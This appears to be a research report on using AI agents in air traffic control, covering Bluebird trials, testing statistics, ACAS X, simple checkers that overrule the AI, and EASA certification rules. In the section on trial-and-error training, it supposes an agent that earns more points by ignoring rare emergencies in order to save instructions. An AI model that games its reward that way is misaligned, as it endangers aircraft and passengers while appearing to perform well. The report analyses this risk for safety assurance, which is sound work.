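Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that Bluebird had begun trials with recorded traffic over London before the January 2025 exam. The most advanced agent at the time controlled traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the layer above it and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article doesn't give the number of aircraft or losses of separation, so that claim is hard to judge. Some of the controllers' comments were about the simulation itself, such as aircraft entering a sector where they wouldn't in reality.

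The project planned to follow this with a shadow trial in 2026. The agent would receive the same live information as the controllers at NATS's center in Swanwick, but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. Researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. Data could flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect real flights.

No results from this trial appear to be public, and it isn't clear whether it has taken place. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) discusses the project's awards and aims but doesn't mention the trial. In November, Procter and Rouncefield wrote that the details of how agents might be deployed "remain unspecified". The "live trial" that Cannon mentions in the CANSO interview is the exam, which used simulated traffic.

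Even a successful live trial might reveal little about emergencies. According to Pepper and colleagues, the twin replays real aircraft until they enter the agent's sector, then simulates them. If the live trial works this way, when a real aircraft loses cabin pressure inside the sector and descends, its simulated copy will continue its flight normally. Simulated pilots will also follow the agent's instructions through a thunderstorm that real pilots would ask to fly around, unless someone programs them to object. The agent would still meet unusual traffic arriving from neighbouring sectors.

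### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator and receives points for good results. Over many attempts, it adjusts a neural network to earn more points. A fast simulator makes this much practice possible. Bluebird's twin can run the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times real speed, so a 30-minute exercise can take as little as nine seconds.

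*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes scenarios for training and testing such an agent in the twin. The agent has to steer aircraft along a route and bring them to the right exit level, using as few instructions as possible. It also has to turn aircraft so that they will stay five miles apart even without further instructions, so ensuring separation is partly built into the task. Each scenario lasts 30 minutes, and the agent can make a decision every six seconds.

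These scenarios contain only one or two aircraft. Two aircraft form a single pair that could conflict, while 10 form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. With more than two aircraft, turning one away from another can also create a conflict with a third. The scenarios are a sensible place to start, but success in them would be weak evidence that an agent could manage a busy sector.

Rare events are especially difficult for this kind of training. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 points for each loss of separation and one point for each instruction it gives. If an emergency happens in one exercise in 100,000, and handling it well prevents one loss of separation, that skill is worth an average of 0.01 points per exercise. A habit that saves one instruction in every exercise is worth 100 times as much. The agent could therefore score higher by ignoring emergencies if this made it slightly more efficient the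 rest of the time.

Developers can counter this by making emergencies far more common in training than in reality. But they still have to decide which emergencies to include, and the agent may do badly on the ones they leave out.

Bad data is another weakness. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a hypothetical case study for people learning to assess AI systems, describes a Bluebird agent advising a controller on live traffic. The agent has always received complete and correct data in the simulator, so if a radar feed drops out or a flight plan is out of date, its advice may become unreliable without any obvious sign to the controller. In the case study, the agent has passed the trainee exam, but Carvell and colleagues report exam results only for Hawk and Falcon.

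### Language models as controllers

A language model can also act as a controller if software describes the traffic to it in text and turns its replies into instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to prompt, build and evaluate such systems. The studies it cites include two from 2024. One, on a system named CHATATC, is about conversational agents that support traffic managers. In the other, Andriuškevičius and Sun explored agents for controlling traffic directly.

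No common test exists for comparing language-model agents with reinforcement-learning agents, and neither kind appears in the published results of the Bluebird exam. Pepper and colleagues write that the project has built five mature agents, using approaches that range from fixed rules to reinforcement learning, but they don't mention any that use language models. Scores from different simulators are hard to compare because each simulator may have its own traffic, permitted instructions and definition of success.

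Some differences between small trained networks and language models are still predictable. A network like the one in the case study, which has about 8,000 adjustable numbers, can answer almost instantly. A language model is much slower if it has to reason at length. In the 45 seconds that the faster fault-finding agent needed per case, two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by 12 nautical miles. But a language model may have learned something about an emergency that never occurred in a simulator, such as why an aircraft that has lost cabin pressure must descend. It can also explain its instruction in words, although a plausible explanation doesn't show that the instruction is safe.

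Results from 2024 are a poor guide to what language models can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, led the fault-finding benchmark in November 2026. But finding faults in computer systems is a different task from keeping aircraft apart, so researchers would have to test newer models in the simulator to learn how well they control traffic.

Language models may be useful sooner for writing the tests. Pepper and colleagues mention recent work that turns written descriptions into traffic scenarios the twin can run. If this also works for emergencies, an instructor could ask for a loss of cabin pressure above a busy crossing point, then vary the altitude, the traffic and the pilots' response. Controllers would need to check that the scenarios are realistic, but that should take less time than setting up each one by hand.

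## How reliable must such a system be, and can testing show it?

Hawk, the agent that passed the most areas of the trainee exam, kept aircraft apart through 90 minutes of simulated traffic. The European safety target for air traffic management works out to no more than one accident in about 65 million flight hours. Even tests far longer than the exam would not show that level of safety.

### Targets for the whole system

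The European figure comes from EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), a requirement usually called ESARR 4. It limits the probability that air traffic management directly contributes to a commercial aircraft accident to 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about 1.5 in 100 million. A contribution, whether from a person, a procedure or equipment, is direct if the accident would not have happened without it.

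The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a target for en-route midair collisions of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each of three dimensions: along the flight path, to the side and vertically. The total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, almost the same as the European number, but ESARR 4 also covers runway collisions and flights into the ground.

Accidents are too rare for tracking safety from month to month, so an older version of ICAO's rules also let states express an acceptable level of safety as the rate of a more common event, such as valid short-term conflict alerts per aircraft movement.

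ESARR 4 sorts the effects of hazards into five classes, from accidents down to no effect on safety, and classifies each hazard by its worst credible effect. The 2001 edition sets a numerical target only for accidents. Providers must meet that target and also improve safety further whenever that is reasonable.

### Dividing the target among the parts

The overall figure covers all hazards combined. EUROCONTROL notes that it must be divided among the parts of the system, but does not prescribe a method. European providers working on a joint scheme assumed 100 hazards for each air traffic control unit. If the European target were divided equally among them, each hazard's share would be 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same providers would tolerate serious incidents 1,000 times as often as accidents.

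Suppose planners allow an AI system to cause one accident per billion flight hours. How much of that allowance it uses up depends on what happens after it makes a mistake. This table uses invented probabilities to compare a tool that advises the controller with a system that instructs aircraft itself.

| After a dangerous output | Advisory tool | System that issues instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails to reject it | 1 in 100 | No controller check |
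| Safety nets and pilots fail to restore separation | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The aircraft actually collide | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that it ends in an accident | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous outputs allowed | 1 per 10,000 flight hours | 1 per million flight hours |

The advisory tool is allowed to be wrong 100 times as often only because the controller is expected to reject its dangerous suggestions. If controllers come to trust it and reject just four out of five, the limit tightens to one dangerous suggestion per 200,000 flight hours.

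According to the aviation news site The Air Current, cockpit systems that order pilots to climb or descend must meet a stricter assurance level than systems that only show nearby traffic. They also cost at least ten times as much.

Detectors need a requirement for the share of emergencies they catch. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one flight in 10,000 has an emergency and that flights last an hour and a half. If one in 100 missed emergencies ends in an accident that an alarm would have prevented, a detector that catches 99% of emergencies would allow 6.7 such accidents per billion flight hours, or about 43% of the whole European target. Catching 99.9% would reduce that share to about 4%.

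Some requirements limit how long a system can be unavailable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an FAA modernization program that allowed one key computer system at most three seconds of downtime a year. They add that rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, or than certain kinds of wrong output. The runway display at LaGuardia, for example, was available throughout the accident.

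### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

When λn is 3, this probability is about 5%. So if a system has run for n hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is no higher than one failure per 100 million hours, they need about 300 million hours without a failure, which is 34,000 years for one system running day and night. If the system fails once during the test, they need about 474 million hours.

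Flight hours add up faster than clock hours, because a control center handles many aircraft at once. This table assumes 200.

| Failure rate to be shown | Flight hours without a failure | Time at one center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 171 years |

A test could therefore support the advisory tool in the earlier example within a week, but a system that issues instructions would need almost two years of testing. Both figures are optimistic. Six calm days in June provide little evidence of how a system performs in storms, and a single bad radar feed can affect all 200 aircraft, so their hours aren't fully independent. For the test to work, someone also has to recognise every dangerous output.

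Testing must start again whenever the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of running the repaired software can justify confidence in it. The need to test again is even greater after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change its answers to almost any input.

The arithmetic for detection is similar. A detector that catches a share d of anomalies will catch n in a row with probability dⁿ. If d is 99%, this probability falls below 5% at 299 anomalies, so testers who want 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99% must see it catch 299 real anomalies in a row. For 99.9%, they need 2,995. If the detector misses one anomaly during the 99% test, the total number of anomalies required rises from 299 to 473.

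At one emergency per 10,000 flights, collecting 299 emergencies takes about three million flights, and collecting 2,995 takes about 30 million. The anomalies must also be independent. Ten aircraft that receive false positions from the same transmitter count as closer to one anomaly than ten. Luvini and colleagues tested a monitor on radio calls that included 12 real violations. Even if it had caught all 12, the test would have shown only that it catches more than 78% of violations.

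### The argument of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

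Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for ways to shorten the testing. One was to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

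Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

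Developers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

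Testers can't easily rule out such shared failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, so the testers might assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a clean test. If the person knew nothing about the system beforehand and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

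P = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of completing another million. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours must have had good reasons before the test began. A developer's good record is one such reason, but a modest one. By a similar formula, a developer who has succeeded in all ten past projects has a 92% chance of succeeding in the next. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

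Software that makes few decisions is an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input an hour and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to the billion-to-one target would take about 32 years. Such a low input rate could suit a planning tool better than a conflict alert. Using 1,000 computers together would now cut the time to 12 days. However, the testing involves ten billion cases, and something has to judge whether each answer was right.

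### Replies to the argument

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. But the results still depend on the program that judges the system's outputs. Suppose this program wrongly accepts one dangerous output in ten. A clean record of 300 million hours is then consistent with a failure rate about 11% higher than if the program caught every dangerous output, which hardly matters. But if the program can't recognize one type of danger, no amount of testing with it will reveal that danger.

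They also argued that the highest reliability anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Other authors had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they denied setting one.

Some of Littlewood and Strigini's critics consider probabilities for design faults meaningless, and would require better working practices without attaching numbers to them. Others accept the 1993 arithmetic and conclude that regulators are right to approve software on the basis of good practice, since nobody can measure the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices still means asking which ones lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability.

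Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in all such cases. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

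In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing before use can't show that software is as safe as avionics requires, but asks whether it must be that reliable. For air traffic control, the answer depends on the protections around the software. The invented figures for the advisory tool allowed one dangerous output per 10,000 flight hours, because controllers, safety nets and luck would usually prevent an accident. But the proof of safety then depends partly on the controllers' error rate, which is also hard to measure.

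The objection that using numbers encourages self-deception has some support. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a very low accident probability given without a confidence level, but it doesn't weaken the case against relying on short tests.

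### What a second detector adds

Redundancy seems to offer a cheap way to reach a demanding target. If two detectors each miss 1% of anomalies independently, both will miss only 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that disables both. If p is the miss rate of each detector and s is the shared fraction:

P(both miss) = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%

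The pair now misses 11 times as many anomalies as independent detectors would. Nearly all of those misses come from the shared cause, so a third detector with the same weakness would lower the miss rate only to about 0.10%.

Making the detectors different helps more than making each one more accurate. Halving each detector's miss rate to 0.5%, with the same shared fraction, lowers the combined miss rate to about 0.05%. Keeping each miss rate at 1% but cutting the shared fraction to one in 100 lowers it to about 0.02%. A radar check on ADS-B positions can therefore add more than a second neural network that reads the same broadcasts. The UK's flight-plan backup lacked this diversity because it ran the same software as the main system.

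A pair of detectors also raises more false alarms than one detector, nearly twice as many if either can trigger an alert and their errors are unrelated. The benefit is also hard to confirm, because showing that a pair misses no more than 0.01% of anomalies would require testing it on about 30,000 real ones.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X, the newer airborne collision avoidance system, shows how designers can gather evidence without waiting for accidents. Its advice comes from the precomputed table described earlier.

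Eurocontrol, quoted in AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), says designers optimised the table for a probabilistic model of the airspace and a set of safety and operational aims. The designers assigned each outcome a penalty rather than training a network on examples, although The Air Current says they developed the data with machine learning.

The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards, one second at a time. For every combination of heights, climb rates and time remaining, it calculates the cost of each possible action:

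cost of action = immediate cost + Σ P(next situation) × lowest cost from there

P(next situation) is the probability of each situation possible one second later. In flight, the equipment looks up the current situation and normally picks the action with the lowest cost.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction to climb carries a penalty of 10, because needless instructions disturb pilots. In one situation, the chance of a collision is 0.05% if the equipment gives no instruction for now and 0.01% if it issues an instruction to climb. The expected penalty is 5 points without the instruction and 11 with it, so the equipment gives no instruction. A few seconds later the other aircraft starts to descend, and the chances become 2% and 0.2%. The expected penalty is now 200 points without the instruction and 30 with it, so the equipment issues the instruction to climb.

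The table gives the best advice only for the model and penalties that the designers chose. Different advice might be safer if pilots respond more slowly than assumed in the model, or if needless instructions reduce their trust in the equipment by more than the 10-point penalty reflects.

### Testing with simulated encounters

Airliners almost never come close to colliding, so flight tests alone would produce too few cases. Researchers instead use recorded radar tracks to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. They then generate many artificial encounters from the model and simulate each one with different equipment.

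Suppose a million simulated encounters end in 2,000 collisions with the older equipment and 1,600 with the new. Chance alone would typically change the difference by about 60, so a gap of 400 is clear evidence of an improvement. This comparison takes far less simulation than one based on ordinary traffic, because every encounter begins with two aircraft already close together. But it only compares two designs, and to estimate accidents per flight hour, researchers also need to know how often such encounters happen.

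The Air Current reports that ACAS X has cut nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a midair collision by 20% compared with the older equipment. The 20% reduction is more impressive than it may sound, because the older equipment was already effective and designers usually have to accept more nuisance alerts to prevent more collisions.

#### Making rare events common

Simulation can also concentrate on the events that matter most. Imagine that a pilot turns towards the other aircraft just after an alert in one encounter out of 100,000. Researchers can make this happen in half of their simulated encounters and then correct for it. Each collision after such a turn counts as:

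weight = real probability ÷ simulated probability = 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002

If 10,000 simulated encounters include 25 collisions after a late turn, and each collision has a weight of 0.00002, the estimated rate of such collisions is 25 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, or 5 in 100 million encounters. An unweighted simulation would need about 20 million encounters to produce one.

The result depends on the assumed frequency of late turns. If they actually happen ten times as often as assumed, the risk from them is ten times as high. The simulation also covers only this danger well. If the 5,000 encounters without a late turn produced no collisions, that would show only that fewer than about 6 in 10,000 such encounters end in a collision. Researchers therefore need to know most of the important dangers before they choose the weights.

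#### Searching for failures

A search program can help find those dangers. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers applied to ACAS X during its development, a program controls the uncertain parts of the simulation, such as sensor errors and the pilots' movements. It earns points for bringing the aircraft closer together and loses points for using improbable events. Over many attempts, it learns to produce the most probable sequences that end in a collision.

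This is an efficient way to find mistakes that developers can then correct. It would also work for an air traffic control agent, for example to find the most ordinary combination of slow climbs and late replies that leads to a loss of separation. But a search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the agent may have none or the search may have missed them. The search also can't produce events that the simulator doesn't include.

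### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those no tester would try. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the equipment tells the pilots of one to climb. They respond within five seconds, accelerate upwards at 8 feet per second squared and then climb at 25 feet per second, or 1,500 feet a minute. Once they have reached that speed, the height gained t seconds after the instruction is at least:

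h = 25 × t − 164 feet

If the other aircraft stays level, a climb instruction given 23 seconds before the two would meet guarantees a gap of about 411 feet. The guarantee also holds for any faster response or stronger climb than the calculation assumes, so one short calculation replaces an unlimited number of tests.

A real proof has to cover other starting heights and speeds, and later instructions that reverse the first one. Researchers worked out conditions covering these cases for an early version of ACAS X and compared them with its table. They found cases where the system's advice conflicted with their theorem.

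The guarantee no longer holds if an assumption fails. If the pilots take ten seconds to respond, the gap after 23 seconds is only about 286 feet. If the other aircraft also climbs, there may be no gap. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, and the rates are much lower near the ground.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof is about a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong, and that people and software can make mistakes in the proof itself. In 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

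Proving something useful about a system that diagnoses anomalies is harder still, because anomalies are hard to define exactly. "Stay 400 feet apart" is easy to write as mathematics, but a confused pilot or a storm about to close a route has no equally exact definition. Developers can prove that a network's output changes little when its input changes slightly, but the network may still be wrong on both inputs.

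### ACAS X in service

Despite this work, ACAS X has almost no service record on airliners. The FAA approved a technical standard for the main airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2020, but The Air Current reported in 2026 that the agency had not yet certified a commercial product. AIN reported in June that the equipment was approved in Europe but that nobody had deployed it there. Cam Morast of ACSS, which makes collision avoidance equipment, told AIN that current rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types, so he expects it in service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress acts.

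Congress may require aircraft that carry the older equipment to upgrade to ACAS Xa, under a bill described by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). In comments on the proposals, NTSB staff worried that overly detailed requirements might hinder its introduction. Funk (2026) reported on 17 November that lawmakers had agreed to require civilian aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic, but still had to settle the military provisions and pass the bill.

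Like the older equipment, ACAS Xa gives pilots no instructions below about 1,000 feet above the ground, partly so that they can move between the two systems without confusion. An average improvement of 20% is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform around airports, where the risk of midair collisions is highest. The 2025 collision near Washington happened below that limit, at about 300 feet.

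The delay has had drawbacks, but it also shows how much evidence a fairly narrow system needs. ACAS X deals with one danger over about a minute and has a short list of possible instructions. An AI controller would face many more situations and choices, and developers would have to simulate all of them before they could run comparable tests.

### A simple checker that can overrule the AI

Developers may not have to prove much about the AI if a simpler program checks each instruction it proposes against fixed rules before the instruction reaches the pilots. For example, the program might require that aircraft stay five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically for the next several minutes, at both the fastest and slowest plausible climb rates. GURU, the system described earlier, uses a rules engine in a similar way.

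The statistics are better than for two ordinary detectors, because a program this small might contain no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini call the chance of this its probability of perfection. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous proposal in 10,000, which about 30,000 clean simulated decisions could show. After studying the code and its proof, reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the checker has any fault. Even if a faulty checker would approve every dangerous proposal, the combined probability is:

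0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

This avoids the problem of hard inputs, because a perfect checker is correct even on inputs the AI gets wrong. But the reasons for doubting the AI must be unrelated to the reasons for doubting the checker. If the developers misunderstood how quickly pilots respond, they may have built the same mistake into the AI, the checker and the simulator.

Even a checker with perfect code can approve an instruction that sends one aircraft towards another if its input is wrong, for example if it receives a spoofed position. It therefore needs radar or some other independent source of position data. A separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs might also help, though it has limits too.

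The checker also checks only the instructions the AI proposes. If the AI misses a conflict and does nothing, the checker has nothing to reject. To catch that mistake, it has to monitor all traffic continuously, which makes it a second conflict detector. It can still be simple, because predicting whether two aircraft will come too close is easier than finding an efficient plan for 20. But it would not detect an emergency that creates no conflict, such as a pilot losing consciousness in empty airspace.

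Finally, the checker must have a safe alternative ready when it rejects something, and must step in while that alternative is still available. A driverless train can usually brake to a halt, but an airliner can't stop in the air, and keeping it on its last heading and altitude may itself cause the conflict. If the alternative is to call a controller, the checker must do so early enough for the controller to understand the traffic. In the earlier example, that meant acting when the aircraft were still 33 miles apart.

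## What evidence should be required before operational use?

No practical amount of testing can show that an AI system meets the strictest safety targets, so regulators also look at how developers built the system, what data they used, and what limits apply to its use. In December 2026, most of the rules for these reviews were still drafts.

### The rules in December 2026

The most detailed plans come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels:

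- Level 0: the AI collects or analyses information that has no link to a decision.
- Level 1: the AI assists a person.
- Level 2: the AI makes decisions or takes actions itself, under human oversight.
- Level 3: the AI operates with little or no human involvement in real time.

A tool that alerts a controller would be at Level 1, as would SMART if it operated in Europe. Project Bluebird's agents fall between Levels 2 and 3, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026).

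EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is a concept paper from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new edition that adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. Concept papers aren't law, but EASA says it already applies its first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

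EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 to turn the guidance into rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each part of aviation, but EASA's summary from September 2026 doesn't list a second proposal. The plan clearly includes air traffic control, because EASA's terms of reference for this work name the regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment.

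The EU's AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. It amended the EU's main aviation law so that rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones must take account of its requirements for high-risk AI (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, 2026). Those requirements cover data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. The details for air traffic control therefore depend on rules that EASA is still writing. Two EU regulations from 2023 already govern the certification of air traffic equipment and the approval of organisations that design or produce it (EASA, *NPA 2025-06*, 2025).

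Industry is writing a technical standard to go with these rules, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the US), for developing aviation systems that use machine learning. The joint committee writing it was formed in 2019 by EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE, its American counterpart. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave a target of 31 December.

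In the US, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety, but its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) comes from the part of the agency that certifies aircraft. Even for aircraft, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify AI systems with confidence. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published two papers on AI in 2024, and Keane and colleagues expect its developing guidance to resemble EASA's. The CAA already recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

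| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover ground systems? |
|---|---|---|
| EU equipment regulations of 2023 | Binding | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but acts through aviation law | Yes, through that law |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Intended, but the detailed rules come later |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, with a new edition in draft | Yes |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft when last listed, in October | Yes |
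| FAA roadmap | Plan | Written for aircraft |
| CAA papers | Guidance | Yes, the CAA regulates UK air traffic control |

### Why the usual software checks don't fit a trained model

Developers of conventional aviation software write down each requirement, then show which lines of code meet it and which tests check those lines. For example, the requirement "alert when an aircraft is more than 300 feet above its cleared altitude" leads to one comparison in the code and tests at 300 and 301 feet. Reviewers also look for code with no requirement behind it, because it might do something nobody intended.

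A trained model may contain thousands of adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to the 300-foot requirement. Reviewers could check every line of the training program, find no mistakes, and still have no reason to expect correct alerts, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development and attributes the gaps in existing standards to that shift.

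EASA's approach is learning assurance, which adds evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle, making a W. The added steps in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), produced with the company Daedalean, include planning the learning process, training the model, checking the result, converting the model for the equipment that will run it, and checking it again.

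The second check matters because conversion can change the model. Suppose the original model gives an aircraft an alert score of 0.503, just over a threshold of 0.5. If the operational computer rounds its calculations more coarsely and gets 0.497, the alert disappears.

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its test data. Here is one simple limit. If a model is wrong on a share e of n independent test cases, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is no higher than about:

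e + √(3 ÷ 2n)

If a system makes errors in 1% of 10,000 test cases, the upper confidence limit on its true error rate is 2.2%. This limit holds only if new cases come from the same kind of traffic as the test cases.

Developers therefore have to show that their data covers the whole operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. EASA suggests dividing these conditions into small blocks and counting the data in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Four measurements with ten bands each make a manageable 10,000 blocks, but ten measurements make ten billion. A sector with 400 flights a day, each visible for 100 radar updates, produces 14.6 million data points a year, enough to put a data point in at most 0.15% of those ten billion blocks. Many of the empty blocks describe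 impossible flights, but someone has to distinguish these from possible flights that are missing from the data.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can certify that a system behaves correctly for every possible input. It notes that researchers have used Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, to prove ten properties of early networks in the ACAS X family.

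EASA has also managed an EU-funded research project on practical ways to meet these requirements. According to EASA's page on the final report, Airbus Protect, France's national testing laboratory and the company Numalis spent two years studying how well models generalise, how robust they are, and whether data is complete and representative.

### What the HUCAN project found

*HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, presents the final results of the EU-funded project of the same name, which began in 2022 and studied how regulators could certify highly automated air traffic systems. They found no standard method for building certification requirements into each stage of an AI system's development. A team can therefore spend years improving accuracy and discover only at the end that it has no evidence of how the system behaves when its data degrades.

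In an earlier paper, *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues also criticised the usual safety analysis. Fault trees, for example, show how broken parts combine to cause an accident. They are less useful when every part works as intended and the danger comes from how people and software interact.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to descend but forgets to type the new altitude into the computer. When the aircraft leaves its old altitude, an altitude alerter sounds, as designed. After a few such alerts, the controller dismisses a real one. A fault tree could easily omit this sequence because no component has failed.

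HUCAN's alternative is a seven-step cycle. The team sets the scope, describes the people and machines involved, lists ordinary variations and rare disturbances, and builds critical scenarios from them. It then assesses each scenario, weighs the results together, and improves the assessment where the uncertainty is too large. The team assesses ten areas, including safety, security, human factors and legal liability.

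The project also compared EASA's guidance with the methods used in SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme. EASA's learning assurance seems to have no direct equivalent in SESAR's methods. SESAR has well-developed ways to test how controllers work with a tool, while EASA lacks standard methods for this. A developer who follows only EASA's guidance or only SESAR's methods will probably miss something important.

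A group of regulators, developers and researchers found the approach sound and useful, but developers said it was hard to apply and its toolbox of 15 methods needed to fit industry practice better. None of the 15 covers learning assurance, which the project left to others. The evidence for the approach is also limited, mainly to expert opinion and a worked example in which AI helps controllers sequence aircraft. Stroeve and colleagues could not use a system in service as the example because they knew of no AI with a medium level of automation in aviation operations.

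### An example: an altitude alerter for one sector

The following example shows what a staged approval could look like. The alerter and its numbers are imaginary.

The trained model would warn an en-route controller when an aircraft is about to pass its cleared altitude. A fixed rule can already warn the controller once the aircraft is 300 feet past that altitude. If the aircraft keeps climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, it will reach the next level, 1,000 feet above the cleared one, 21 seconds later. Radar updates every six seconds, so the controller may get only 15 seconds' warning. Another fixed rule could compare the cleared altitude with the one the pilots selected on the autopilot, which many transponders send. The model is meant to give earlier warning in more cases by also using the aircraft's type and rate of climb.

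#### Stated use and hazards

The developer states that the alerter gives up to 30 seconds' warning in one sector. It doesn't suggest instructions or replace short-term conflict alert. It needs a working transponder, fresh radar data and a cleared altitude in the computer. When any of these is missing, it must mark the aircraft as not covered, because controllers could otherwise take the absence of an alert to mean that the aircraft is safe.

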